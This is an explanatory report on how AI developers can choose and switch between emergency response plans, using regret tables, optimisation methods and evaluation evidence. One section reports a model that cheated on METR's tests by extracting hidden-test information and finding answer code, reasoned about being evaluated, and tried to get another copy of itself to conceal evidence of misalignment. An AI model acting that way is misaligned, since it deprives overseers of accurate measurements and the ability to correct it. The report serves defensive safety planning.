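A developer that has listed its threats and drafted some plans can choose a plan with a table and a little arithmetic. The following table is a made-up example. Each number is a plan's regret in one scenario, so a zero marks the best of the five plans in that column.

| Response plan | 1. False alarm | 2. Contained misuse | 3. Misuse, rivals close | 4. Weights at risk | 5. Model acts beyond its authority | 6. Spread outside |
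|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0 | 30 | 25 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Restrict access | 8 | 0 | 5 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Secure and limit | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| Halt | 40 | 25 | 35 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Withdraw and notify | 60 | 45 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 0 |

In scenario 3, other developers are about to have the same capability, and in scenario 6, copies of the model are running on computers that the developer doesn't control. "Secure and limit" means moving the weights to isolated storage and switching off risky functions. "Halt" means pausing training and use until the developer understands the problem. "Withdraw and notify" means ending the model's release and bringing in the authorities. We assume that the preparation is in place and that the developer always recognizes which scenario it is in.

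### The best set of each size

A developer that may keep only one plan chooses the one whose worst regret in the table is smallest. Halting has the smallest, at 40, and securing is next at 45.

To judge a pair of plans, the developer takes the smaller of the two numbers in each column. Securing and halting together give 15, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 15, so their worst regret is 15. Each of the other nine pairs has a worst regret of at least 20. The same method works for larger sets of plans.

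| Plans kept | Sets to compare | Best set | Worst regret | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Halt | 40 | False alarm |
| 2 | 10 | Secure, halt | 15 | False alarm and spread outside |
| 3 | 10 | Secure, halt and any other | 15 | At least one of the same two |
| 4 | 5 | All but monitor | 8 | False alarm |
| 5 | 1 | All | 0 | None |

Adding a third plan does not reduce the worst regret, but adding a fourth nearly halves it. With two plans, the developer has a regret of 15 at both ends of the table, because securing is too strict for a false alarm and halting comes too late for a model that has already spread. Adding only restriction leaves the regret at 15 for a spread, and adding only withdrawal leaves it at 15 for a false alarm. Adding both lowers the worst regret to 8. A developer that stopped adding plans as soon as one failed to reduce the worst regret would miss this improvement.

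The third plan does help in scenarios other than the worst. Adding restriction to securing and halting lowers regret from 15 to 8 in a false alarm and from 10 to 0 in contained misuse. Average regret across the six scenarios, weighted equally, falls from 6.7 to 3.8, compared with 4.2 if the developer adds monitoring or withdrawal instead. The average is a reasonable tie-breaker between sets with the same worst regret, although the equal weights are arbitrary.

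### What it costs to keep a plan ready

If only regret mattered, the developer should keep all five plans, but keeping them ready takes resources. Suppose this upkeep is $c$ per plan, in the same units as regret. The developer then wants the set of plans with the lowest sum of worst regret and total upkeep.

| Plans kept | Total | c = 3 | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 + c | 43 | 50 | **70** |
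| 2 | 15 + 2c | 21 | **35** | 75 |
| 3 | 15 + 3c | 24 | 45 | 105 |
| 4 | 8 + 4c | 20 | 48 | 128 |
| 5 | 5c | **15** | 50 | 150 |

Five plans and two plans have the same total when $5c=15+2c$, or $c=5$. Two plans and one have the same total when $15+2c=40+c$, or $c=25$. The developer should therefore keep all five plans if upkeep per plan is below 5, two if it is between 5 and 25, and only the halting plan if it is above 25.

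Four plans never give the lowest total, because they beat two only if upkeep is below 3.5, and five beat four whenever upkeep is below 8. The fourth plan still matters in the calculation, because a developer with an upkeep of 3 might see the total rise from 21 to 24 with the third plan and stop there, even though five plans would bring it down to 15.

Upkeep accumulates while the developer waits. Suppose the upkeep for each plan is 2 a year. If the developer expects to need its plans within two years, upkeep adds up to 4 per plan, and it should keep all five. If it must keep them ready for five years, upkeep adds up to 10 per plan, and it should keep two.

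The totals also count the worst regret in full, as if the emergency were certain. A developer that sees only a one in ten chance of using its plans might count a tenth of the regret, which affects the choice as much as multiplying upkeep by ten. With $c=3$, it would then keep one plan instead of five. This brings back the probabilities that the regret rule was supposed to avoid. A developer that doesn't trust its estimate of that chance has a reason to keep more plans than the estimate would justify.

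Plans seldom cost the same to keep. Monitoring might add no cost, since the company does it anyway. If each of the other plans costs 15, the total of regret and cost is $25+15=40$ for monitoring and halting, and $15+30=45$ for securing and halting. The pair with the higher regret now has the lower total. When several plans share a preparation, such as secure storage, the developer should count its cost only once.

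### Starting from a tolerance

A board may find it easier to say how much regret it would accept than how many plans it wants. A plan *covers* a scenario if its regret there is no higher than the most the board would accept. The task is then to find the fewest plans that together cover every scenario.

| Response plan | Scenarios covered, tolerance 15 | Scenarios covered, tolerance 10 |
|---|---|---|
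| Monitor | 1 | 1 |
| Restrict access | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Secure and limit | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Halt | 5, 6 | 5 |
| Withdraw and notify | 6 | 6 |

With a tolerance of 15, securing and halting together cover every scenario, and no single plan does. With a tolerance of 10, the developer needs four plans. Only securing covers scenario 4, only halting covers 5, and only withdrawal covers 6. None of these three covers a false alarm, so the developer must add monitoring or restriction. Restriction is the better choice, with a worst regret of 8 instead of 10.

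The quickest way to read such a table is to look for scenarios that only one plan covers. At any tolerance below 20, only securing covers scenario 4 and only halting covers scenario 5, so every acceptable set contains both. The developer needs four plans at tolerances from 8 up to 15 and two from 15 up to 40, but no tolerance requires exactly three.

Three plans can be the right number if the board sets a stricter tolerance for the gravest scenario. With a limit of 5 for a model that has spread and 15 for everything else, only withdrawal covers scenario 6, so the developer needs securing, halting and withdrawal. It needs the same three if halting is unworkable in scenario 6, because halting then can't cover that scenario.

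Kurtz uses the same construction to find the smallest set of plans that matches full adaptation. He sets the tolerance to the worst-case cost under full adaptation, and a plan covers a scenario only if it is also workable there. When the cost is regret, the tolerance is zero, so the developer in the example needs all five plans.

The reverse problem is to find the lowest possible tolerance for a fixed number of plans. Mathematicians call it the *p-center problem*. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) states it as choosing at most $p$ facilities so that the cost of serving the worst-placed client stays below a limit. Here the plans are the facilities, the scenarios are the clients and regret is the cost of service.

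A developer can find the best pair of plans by repeated guessing. The table contains 15 different numbers, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret must be one of them. The developer first tries the middle number, 30, and finds that two plans are enough to keep regret at or below it in every scenario. It then tries 10, which is too strict, then 20, which works, and finally 15, which also works. These four checks show that the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 15. A table with a thousand different numbers would need only ten checks.

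Arslan, Poss and Silva (2022) apply this to problems with far too many plans to fit in a table, in *Min-sup-min robust combinatorial optimization with few recourse solutions*. An earlier version of their paper, *Min-max-min robust combinatorial optimization with few recourse solutions*, describes an algorithm that lists the good plans, adds scenarios as needed, and matches plans to scenarios using a p-center problem and this kind of search. The algorithm works when there aren't too many good plans to list.

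### Methods for larger problems

#### Trying every set

Five plans can be combined into 31 sets, which a person can check in an afternoon. Twenty plans can be combined into about a million, which a computer can check in seconds or minutes. If the developer will keep no more than four of the twenty, only 6,195 sets remain.

Exhaustive search fails when the developer builds plans out of separate measures. Thirty yes-or-no measures give about a billion possible plans and almost $6\times10^{17}$ pairs of plans. A developer can usually draft a dozen sensible combinations instead, at the risk of leaving out a good one.

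#### The greedy method

For a given tolerance, the greedy method first selects the plan that covers the most scenarios. It then selects the plan that covers the most of the remaining scenarios, and repeats this until every scenario is covered. With a tolerance of 15, it selects securing, which covers four scenarios, and then halting, which covers the other two.

The greedy method can pick more plans than necessary. Suppose one plan covers scenarios 1 to 4, a second covers the odd-numbered scenarios and a third covers the even-numbered ones. The method starts with the first plan and then has to add both of the others, even though those two alone cover every scenario.

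Kurtz shows that, for $t$ scenarios, the greedy method never needs more than $1+\ln t$ times the smallest possible number of plans. For six scenarios this factor is about 2.8, so if two plans would be enough, the guarantee allows up to five. The first step gives a more useful check. If no plan covers more than four of the six scenarios, at least $6/4$ plans are needed, which rounds up to two. The greedy answer at a tolerance of 15 is therefore the best possible. At a tolerance of 10, no plan covers more than three scenarios, so the check again gives a lower bound of two, although the developer needs four.

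In his version, a computer solves an optimization problem at each step to construct the plan that covers the most remaining scenarios, so it doesn't need a list of plans. He tested it on random problems in which a plan is a selection from a list of items. It never took more than 800 seconds and found sets much smaller than the number of scenarios. However, the number of plans it found exceeded the number he could prove necessary by 100 to 400 percent. The true minimum could be anywhere in that range, since no method could find it in reasonable time. The method also assumes there is no preparation to choose, so a developer would have to fix its preparation first or repeat the calculation for each option.

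Subramanyam and colleagues use a different greedy method when the number of plans is fixed. They find the best single plan, keep it, find the best second plan to go with it, and so on. In the example, this selects halting first and securing second, and then three plans tie for third. A developer that breaks the tie by adding monitoring ends up with a worst regret of 10 instead of 8 for four plans, because it can't remove monitoring later.

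The method was tested on networks where a planner picks several routes before learning the travel times. After one minute, its sets of two, three and four routes were within 0.3 percent of the best known results. Two routes were about 8.3 percent better than one, while ten were only about 0.1 percent better than eight.

Those gains depend on a threat that changes the plans' costs. Subramanyam and colleagues note that the method can't improve on a single plan if costs are certain and the threat affects only which plans work. The earlier example of attackers with limited resources shows why. The best single plan there cost 20, and the best pair cost 15. If the developer starts with the best single plan, any cheaper plan it adds will fail against some attack, and it must then fall back on the first plan at a cost of 20. The developer can reach the best pair only by giving up the first plan.

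#### Branch and bound

The exact method of Subramanyam and colleagues avoids this trap because it can revise every plan. It decides which plan will handle which threat, and examines only as many threats as it needs:

1. Start with K plans and no threats assigned to any of them.
2. Find the preparation and plans with the lowest worst-case cost, counting only the assigned threats and using each plan only for its own.
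3. Search all threats for one that every plan handles at a higher cost than this, or can't handle at all.
4. If there is none, record the plan set as the best so far.
5. If there is one, create K branches, and assign the new threat to a different plan in each.
6. Drop any branch whose cost is already at least as high as the best recorded set. Repeat from step 2 until no branches remain.

Dropping branches is safe because assigning more threats never lowers a branch's cost. The method also works with regret in place of cost. The next table shows this for the six scenarios and two plans, A and B, always taking the branch with the lowest regret first. The first assignment needs no second branch because A and B are still interchangeable.

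| Scenarios for A | Scenarios for B | Best A and B | Worst regret so far | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | Withdraw; none yet | 0 | A false alarm would give 60, so branch on scenario 1 |
| 6 and 1 | None | Halt; none yet | 40 | Leave for later |
| 6 | 1 | Withdraw; monitor | 0 | Weights at risk would give 35, so branch on scenario 4 |
| 6 and 4 | 1 | Halt; monitor | 20 | Leave for later |
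| 6 | 1 and 4 | Withdraw; secure | 15 | A model beyond its authority would give 20, so branch on scenario 5 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 and 4 | Halt; secure | 15 | No scenario exceeds 15, so record the pair |
| 6 | 1, 4 and 5 | Withdraw; secure | 30 | Drop |

The recorded pair has a regret of 15. The remaining branches, at 40 and 20, can't beat it, so the search ends without having to assign scenarios 2 and 3. Skipping scenarios makes little difference in a table this small, but it becomes essential when there are infinitely many possible threats.

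Even so, the method often fails on larger problems. Subramanyam and colleagues gave it two hours for each of 100 random networks of each size. With 20 locations, it found the best set of two routes and proved it was the best in 99 cases, and did the same for four routes in 70. With 50 locations, it succeeded in two cases for two routes and none for four. When choosing investments, it solved every case with 10 projects, but with 30 projects it solved only one case for two plans and none for four.

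The computer spent most of that time proving that its answer was optimal. For the largest networks, it usually found a set of four routes as good as the final set within a minute. This is encouraging for a developer, who has little use for a proof of optimality when the costs are guesses.

These tests date from 2018, but exact methods are still slow. *Scalable Finite Adaptability via Polyhedral Partition and Learning* reported in June 2026 that existing exact methods hit a two-hour time limit on most investment problems with 30 projects, four unknowns and four plans. The paper's method learns how to divide the threats into regions and computes the plans for different regions in parallel. It handled larger problems and gave better results when threats affected which plans were workable. Exact methods remained well suited to problems where only costs were uncertain.

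#### When more plans are easier to find

Finding a large plan set can be easier than finding a small one. In his 2021 paper, Kurtz considers plans made of $n$ yes-or-no measures, with linear costs, a convex uncertainty set and no preparation stage. If a computer can quickly find the best plan for any known threat, it can also quickly find the best set of $n$ plans, but finding the best set of a small fixed number of plans, such as two, is NP-hard. He therefore analyzes a shortcut that computes the best $n$ plans and keeps the K with the largest shares in their best mixture. In earlier experiments, this often came close to the best possible set. The shortcut doesn't carry over to the six-scenario table, since six separate scenarios don't form a convex set.

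### Why the hardness result matters little here

Kurtz proves that finding the smallest number of plans that matches full adaptation is NP-hard for a finite list of scenarios, even when the threat changes only costs. His proof uses *set cover*, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a given number of groups, chosen from a list, can include every member of a population. Kurtz turns each member into a scenario and each group into a plan that saves 1 in its members' scenarios and nothing in the others. K plans then match full adaptation exactly when the corresponding K groups include everyone. A fast method for choosing plans would therefore also solve set cover, for which no fast method is known.

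The theorem describes how the work grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't make small problems difficult. Each added candidate plan doubles the number of possible sets. A developer with 10 candidates has only 1,023 sets to check, while 60 candidates would form more than $10^{18}$. Fixing the number of plans also helps. *Min-max-min Robust Combinatorial Optimization Subject to Discrete Uncertainty* finds that, for a list of scenarios, computing a fixed number of plans is essentially no harder than computing a single robust one.

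A developer that wants to keep two or three plans will therefore find it far harder to fill in the table than to choose the plans from it. Even thirty ratings require a lot of judgment from a few people, and a mistake in one rating can affect the result more than the choice of algorithm does.

### Testing the answer

The developer should find out how large an error in the ratings could change its choice. A lemma in *Scalable Finite Adaptability via Polyhedral Partition and Learning* implies that, if no rating changes by more than a given amount, the worst regret of a plan set can't change by more than that amount. Securing and halting have a worst regret of 15, and the next-best pairs have 20, so securing and halting must remain a best pair if every rating is accurate to within 2.5. If the errors are in the underlying costs, the margin is only 1.25, because regret is the difference between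 two costs and both may be wrong.

Nobody can rate an AI emergency that precisely on a scale that runs to 90. But the guarantee allows for the unlikely case in which all the errors favor the same rival pair, and the chosen pair can remain the best choice despite much bigger errors in particular ratings. Suppose halting after a false alarm has a regret of 60 instead of 40, perhaps because customers leave for good. The best single plan changes from halting to securing, but the best pair stays the same because the developer would use the pair's other plan for a false alarm.

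The ratings to check first are the two 15s that set the pair's worst regret. Suppose halting does less good than expected once copies have spread, and its regret there is 25. Securing and halting now have a worst regret of 25, and securing and withdrawal become the best pair with 20. Adding halting to that pair lowers the worst regret to 15, so the third plan is no longer useless. (If the developer wants to raise a rating of zero, it has to return to the costs and recalculate the whole column, since some plan must always be best.)

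It can also delete one scenario at a time. Securing and halting remain a best pair whichever scenario is deleted, though restriction and halting tie with them when scenario 4 is deleted, and securing and withdrawal tie with them when scenario 5 is deleted. The finding about the third plan is much more sensitive to these deletions. Without the false alarm, adding withdrawal lowers the worst regret from 15 to 10, and without the spread, adding restriction lowers it from 15 to 8.

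Adding a scenario is a harder test, because it can raise a set's worst regret but never lower it. Suppose someone copies the weights in the same week that customers misuse the model, and the regrets, in the order of the table, are 80, 55, 25, 30 and 0. The worst regret is then 25 for securing and halting, 20 for securing and withdrawal, and 15 for all three plans together.

The developer should also test its list of candidate plans, because regret depends on which plans it compares. Suppose someone proposes asking cloud companies to delete the escaped copies, a plan that would score 10 better than withdrawal in scenario 6 but have a regret of 80 in every other scenario. Adding it raises every other plan's regret in scenario 6 by 10, and the best pair again becomes securing and withdrawal. The developer should therefore settle its list of serious candidates before it looks at the results.

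Withdrawal added nothing as a third plan on the original table, but it helps if halting works badly after a spread or if the double emergency is added to the scenarios. In each case, the worst regret rises to 25 with the original pair of plans but stays at 15 with securing, halting and withdrawal. A developer that takes either possibility seriously therefore has a good reason to maintain the third plan if its upkeep is below 10.

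Securing also belongs to a best pair in all these tests. A developer that can prepare one plan this quarter and another the next might therefore start with securing, even though halting is the best single plan. Its worst regret would be 45 instead of 40 until the second plan is ready, but it would be less likely to have started with a plan outside the best pair.

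## Choosing a plan when the threat appears

So far the developer has always known which scenario it was in. In practice, it is more likely to have one alarming test result and several scenarios that could explain it. It must choose a plan based on that evidence, collect more evidence, and change the plan if the new evidence supports a different scenario.

### From the first signal to the last switch

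A developer can divide this work into five steps. The people and time limits below are invented to fit the earlier sample plan for a cyber model.

| Step | What it needs | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | A list of events that count, and someone on duty to record them | Any engineer may report one, and no manager may delete it | 1 hour |
| Provisional plan | The table of plans and scenarios | The head of security or a deputy | 4 hours |
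| Further tests | Stored logs, spare computing power, testers who didn't build the model | The head of security, with at least one outside team | 7 days |
| Confirmed plan | Written reasons for excluding each scenario | The head of security and the board's safety committee | 2 days |
| Switch or end | Measurements to watch, and values that require action | The head of security may tighten the plan alone, but needs the committee to loosen it | Weekly review |

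From the second step on, the developer takes the plan with the smallest worst regret over the scenarios that the evidence hasn't excluded.

Suppose the developer keeps all five plans from the six-scenario table. On Monday its model breaks into 4 of 20 practice systems in each of two runs, and security staff notice an unexplained transfer from the server that holds the weights. The test results could still be luck, so a false alarm remains possible. Nothing suggests that the model acted beyond its authority, so the developer rules out only the scenario in which it did. Across the other five scenarios, halting has a worst regret of 40, securing has 45, and every other plan has at least 60, so the developer halts.

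On Tuesday the staff trace the transfer to a routine backup that never left the building. This rules out two scenarios, that the weights are at risk and that copies have spread, and restriction now has the smallest worst-case regret, at 8. The developer lets vetted customers back in. By Friday, ten more runs have confirmed the cyber ability and ruled out a false alarm. Restriction is still the best plan, so the committee confirms it. Two months later a rival announces a similar model, and the developer switches to securing the weights and limiting risky functions.

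The developer could choose a plan on Monday without identifying the true scenario, but it had to be careful about which scenarios it ruled out. If the staff had wrongly cleared the transfer while copies were spreading, restriction would have had a regret of 70.

People will argue about such exclusions. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block coordinated action, as it has in climate negotiations. Keeping the provisional plan in force during the argument protects the model if there is a deadlock. But it also gives people who like that plan a reason never to finish the tests, so the tests need a seven-day limit, after which the committee has to decide on the evidence it has.

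### Why severity is easy to misread

Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, warned that companies' reports can blur the difference between exploring what a model can do and finding an upper limit on its abilities. To find that limit, testers must give the model increasingly hard tasks until it starts to fail. If it never fails, they learn only that it can do at least the hardest task they had.

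Painter, METR's policy director, thought such tasks were becoming difficult to make. METR had spent months building research problems that would occupy a skilled person for eight hours, and models already did roughly as well on them as people did in their first two hours. He expected models to soon match what people could do in the full eight hours.

By June 2026, METR could not reliably measure the *50 percent time horizon* of a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted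 these cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considers none of the estimates robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. If a developer had promised to restrict any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, it would keep this model on sale under the standard method's estimate but restrict it under either of the other two.

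METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Checking an implausible number against the trend is sensible, but reasoning from a trend tends to miss a sudden jump, which is when a developer most needs a good test. METR also had to obtain OpenAI's approval before publishing. It says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

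A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that can recognize a test could conceal abilities during it, though METR's observation doesn't prove that this model did. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

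METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behavior, since this suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse behavior. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. A developer therefore shouldn't relax its plan just because its monitors report fewer incidents.

Other harms appear only after release. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, mentions psychological harm to vulnerable people who use a model for a long time, which a week of testing would probably miss. Painter suggested basing some triggers on incident reports or, for automated AI research, on how much a company's own staff use the model. An incident-based trigger can fire only after something has gone wrong, so it is better for correcting a plan than for choosing the first one.

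### What a wrong reading costs

Suppose copies of the model have spread, but the developer reads the evidence as a false alarm. If it keeps all five plans, it will choose monitoring, which has a regret of 90. If it keeps only securing and halting, it will choose securing, with a regret of 45. If halting is its only plan, it will halt despite the misreading, with a regret of 15. Halting's worst regret is 40, when the alarm really is false.

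A bigger plan set therefore does better when the developer reads the threat correctly and can do much worse when it doesn't. Let $p$ be the chance that the developer makes the most damaging misreading possible in the scenario it is in. Assume that it otherwise reads the scenario correctly, and that it always follows its reading. With five plans, its regret is 0 after a correct reading and at most 90 after a wrong one, so the worst expected regret is $90p$. With securing and halting, the worst case is a model that has spread, where the regret is 15 after a correct reading and 45 after a wrong one:

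$$15(1-p)+45p=15+30p.$$

These are equal at $p=0.25$, and above that the two plans are better than the five. The next table adds the best set of four.

| Plans kept | Worst expected regret | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 90p | **9** | 22.5 | 36 | 81 |
| All but monitor | The larger of 8 + 52p and 70p | 13.2 | **21** | 28.8 | 63 |
| Secure, halt | 15 + 30p | 18 | 22.5 | **27** | 42 |
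| Halt | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** |

The four plans other than monitoring are the best set when $p$ is between about 0.21 and 0.32, because monitoring does the most damage in the wrong scenario. With upkeep, smaller sets become better at lower values of $p$. If upkeep is 2 per plan, two plans beat five once $p$ exceeds 0.15.

The size of the errors matters more than their frequency. Suppose the developer often misreads the scenario but is never more than one column off in the table. With five plans, no such mistake has a regret above 30, and the worst expected regret is $30p$. With only securing and halting, it is the larger of $30p$ and 15. Ignoring upkeep, the five plans are therefore never worse by this measure, however often the developer errs. Confusing scenarios 3 and 4 causes no regret, because securing is the best plan for both.

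The calculation also assumes that the developer trusts every reading. A developer with five plans can instead leave out monitoring and choose among the other four until several independent tests agree. If a developer allows for its own errors, extra plans do no harm apart from their upkeep. But a developer under commercial pressure may find it easier to go without a lenient plan than to refuse to use one it already has.

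### Margins, precaution and reversible plans

A developer can guard against underestimating a threat by setting the trigger below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose it lowers the trigger in the cyber test from 3 successful break-ins out of 20 to 2. The test would then miss a model with a 30 percent success rate in less than 1 percent of runs, instead of about 4 percent. But it would also flag a tolerable model with a 10 percent success rate in 61 percent of runs, up from 32 percent.

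A safety margin helps only if it is larger than the measurement error. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times its lowest. To allow for an error that large, a developer would have to set its trigger at one twenty-fourth of the dangerous level, and ordinary models would constantly set it off.

The developer can instead treat a model as dangerous whenever it cannot rule out that it is. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the milder plan, and works even if nobody can say how large the error might be. OpenAI has done this several times. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on the web, as High in biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity.

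According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the company is treating all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in both categories, including the fastest and cheapest. None reached High for self-improvement. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as possibly Critical in August and definitely Critical in September, which resembled a provisional plan followed by a confirmed one.

A mistaken High rating does OpenAI relatively little harm if the required safeguards already exist, but a mistaken Critical rating does more because it also slows the company's own researchers. OpenAI can therefore reasonably require somewhat better evidence for a Critical rating, provided that the provisional safeguards are in place while it collects that evidence.

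Testers may eventually be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in any new leading model. A rule that acts on "cannot rule out" would then always select the same strict plan, and the developer would have no use for the others. Mengesha observes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, and that missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

Starting with the plan that is easiest to reverse reduces the regret from false alarms. Suppose the regret of 40 from halting after a false alarm builds up evenly over 40 days. A five-day halt while the developer runs more tests would then cause a regret of 5. If the developer monitors for those five days while copies of the model spread, it may suffer most of the regret of 90, because it can't call the copies back. Monitoring can therefore have the least reversible consequences, even though it is the easiest plan to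 cancel. The best provisional plan is often severe but short. The regret from short halts is no longer small if false alarms are frequent, since one unnecessary five-day halt a month adds up to a regret of 60 in a year.

### Paying for information first

None of these precautions makes the developer's reading of the situation more accurate. The developer can also investigate before it chooses a plan, but it seldom has time to investigate everything. Suppose it keeps all five plans, has no idea which of the six scenarios it is in, and can get a reliable answer to one question.

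| Question | Scenarios it separates | Best plan for each answer | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Halt | 40 |
| Are rivals close to the same capability? | 3 from the rest | Secure if yes, halt if no | 40 |
| Is the alarm false? | 1 from the rest | Monitor if yes, halt if no | 35 |
| Is the threat worse than misuse by customers? | 4, 5 and 6 from the rest | Halt if yes, restrict if no | 20 |
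| Has the model exceeded its authority or spread? | 5 and 6 from the rest | Halt if yes, secure if no | **15** |

An answer to the last question is worth a loss of up to 25, including any loss from delay. The first question is worth nothing by this standard, although a board might well ask it before any other. A question with two possible answers can direct the developer to at most two plans, however many the developer has prepared.

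An unreliable answer is worth less. If the investigation has a 20 percent chance of making the most damaging error, the worst expected regret is $15+30\times0.2=21$, and the value of the answer falls from 25 to 19.

Operations researchers call this problem *decision-dependent information discovery*. Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2020), in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, combine it with a limited plan set. Apart from slight changes of notation, their problem is

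$$\min_{x,\,w,\,y^1,\dots,y^K}\;\max_{\bar\xi}\;\min_{i=1,\dots,K}\;\max_{\xi\in\Xi(w,\bar\xi)}\; f(x,w,y^i,\xi).$$

The new decision $w$ records which unknowns the developer pays to investigate. The threat then takes some value $\bar\xi$, but the developer sees only the parts it investigated. $\Xi(w,\bar\xi)$ is the set of all threats consistent with what it saw. The developer chooses the plan with the lowest worst-case cost over that set, and the final maximum represents the worst threat in the set. If the developer investigates everything, the set contains only the true threat and the formula becomes ordinary K-adaptability. If it investigates nothing, it has no new information to help it choose among its plans.

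In this version the developer chooses $w$ along with its preparation and plans, before the threat appears. This is realistic for an AI developer because staff can trace a suspicious transfer only if the company has kept the logs, and outside testers can start on Tuesday only if they already have a contract.

Vayanos and colleagues give an example of how few plans the developer may then need. For each of two unknowns, the decision maker must answer yes if it exceeds a small number and no if it falls below. The only workable choice is to investigate both. Four plans, one for each combination of answers, solve the problem exactly. An earlier method, which divided the range of each unknown into equal intervals, needed 1,999 dividing points per unknown and more than 80 million yes-or-no variables to find a workable solution.

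Vayanos and colleagues also describe emergency planners who can send a few helicopters to survey damaged areas before deploying response teams. Training the teams in many plans would be hard, so the planners may accept a somewhat worse result to have fewer plans. They call this loss the "price of usability."

The earlier limit of $n+1$ plans still holds here if costs are linear and the uncertainty set has flat sides. In Kurtz's proof, each plan's remaining worst-case cost, once the developer has seen part of the threat, is the maximum value of a linear problem. The equivalent minimization problem, called the dual, expresses that cost as the smallest of several linear functions of the observed values. The cost is therefore concave in those values, as the theorem requires.

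Choosing what to investigate can be hard even when choosing the action afterwards is easy. In *Robust decision-dependent information discovery is harder than robust optimization*, Chen, German and colleagues (2026) consider a decision maker who must buy two items from a list and can first learn the true costs of a fixed number of them. The total amount by which the costs can rise is limited. They prove that finding the best costs to learn is NP-hard. But checking any particular choice is easy, so a developer that can carry out two of eight possible investigations has only 28 pairs to compare.

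The bigger obstacle is that these models assume an investigation reveals the exact value, while a test of an AI model's abilities usually only narrows the range. Chen and colleagues mention an extension called controllable uncertainty, in which observation reduces the uncertainty without removing it. That describes AI evaluations better. Some facts can't be learned in time, however much one spends. Vayanos and colleagues note that seismic surveys give only a rough idea of how much oil a field holds, and the company learns the true volume only after building an expensive platform and starting to drill. Similarly, a developer may learn how much harm an AI model does only by releasing it.

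### Signposts and switching

If some facts about the threat will emerge only later, the developer should decide in advance what would make it change plans. Water managers face a slower version of this problem, because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes choosing a sequence of actions instead of a single one.

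Each action works until conditions reach an *adaptation tipping point*, where it no longer meets its objectives. The time this happens is the action's *sell-by date*, which depends on the scenario and which planners need to estimate only roughly. In an illustration for the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, the existing water plan would probably last about 30 years, and improvements would add about 10 more. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like a subway map, showing which actions they can switch to when one stops working. They then pick two to four preferred routes and take early steps to keep them open.

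An AI developer could draw a small map of this kind. Restriction might work until rivals release similar models, which the developer expects in 6 to 12 months. If secure storage takes four months to build, the developer has to start within two months to have it ready by the earliest date.

The developer then needs *signposts*, the information it tracks to see whether the plan is still working, and a trigger for each. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. The examples in the table are invented for a developer that is serving only vetted customers.

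| Response | What it does | Signpost reaches its trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Protects the plan without changing it | Customers are sharing passwords | Require a hardware key at login |
| Corrective | Adjusts the plan | Two vetted customers have attacked other companies | Switch off the function that writes exploits |
| Capitalizing | Uses an opportunity | Software makers have patched most of the flaws the model found | Vet and admit more defenders |
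| Reassessment | Reconsiders the whole plan | Copies of the weights are on the internet | Start the plan for stolen weights |

Useful signposts give warning before the harm occurs. Serious attacks are rare, so a developer that waits for one will learn little until it is too late. Counting blocked attempts each week will show a trend sooner. The developer should require more evidence to loosen a plan than to tighten it, or it may keep switching back and forth. For example, it might tighten the plan after five successful jailbreaks in a week but loosen it only after four weeks with none.

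Haasnoot and colleagues call the Rhine Delta case a first, tentative test with many simplifying assumptions. They also quote an older warning that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. The delta's managers have decades to notice a tipping point, while OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to Critical in less than a month, so the method helps an AI developer only if somebody watches the signposts daily and the next plan is nearly ready. Mengesha notes that without continuous investment, such monitoring decays into periodic check-ins that give neither early warning nor useful intelligence.

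### When no plan fits

Some threats won't match any of the scenarios. Mengesha describes a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so no one is sure how dangerous it is. In another case, a cyberattack disrupts a research laboratory and compromises its biosafety procedures, so it falls into two categories that companies plan for separately. He finds that current frameworks have no explicit triggers or responses for such cases.

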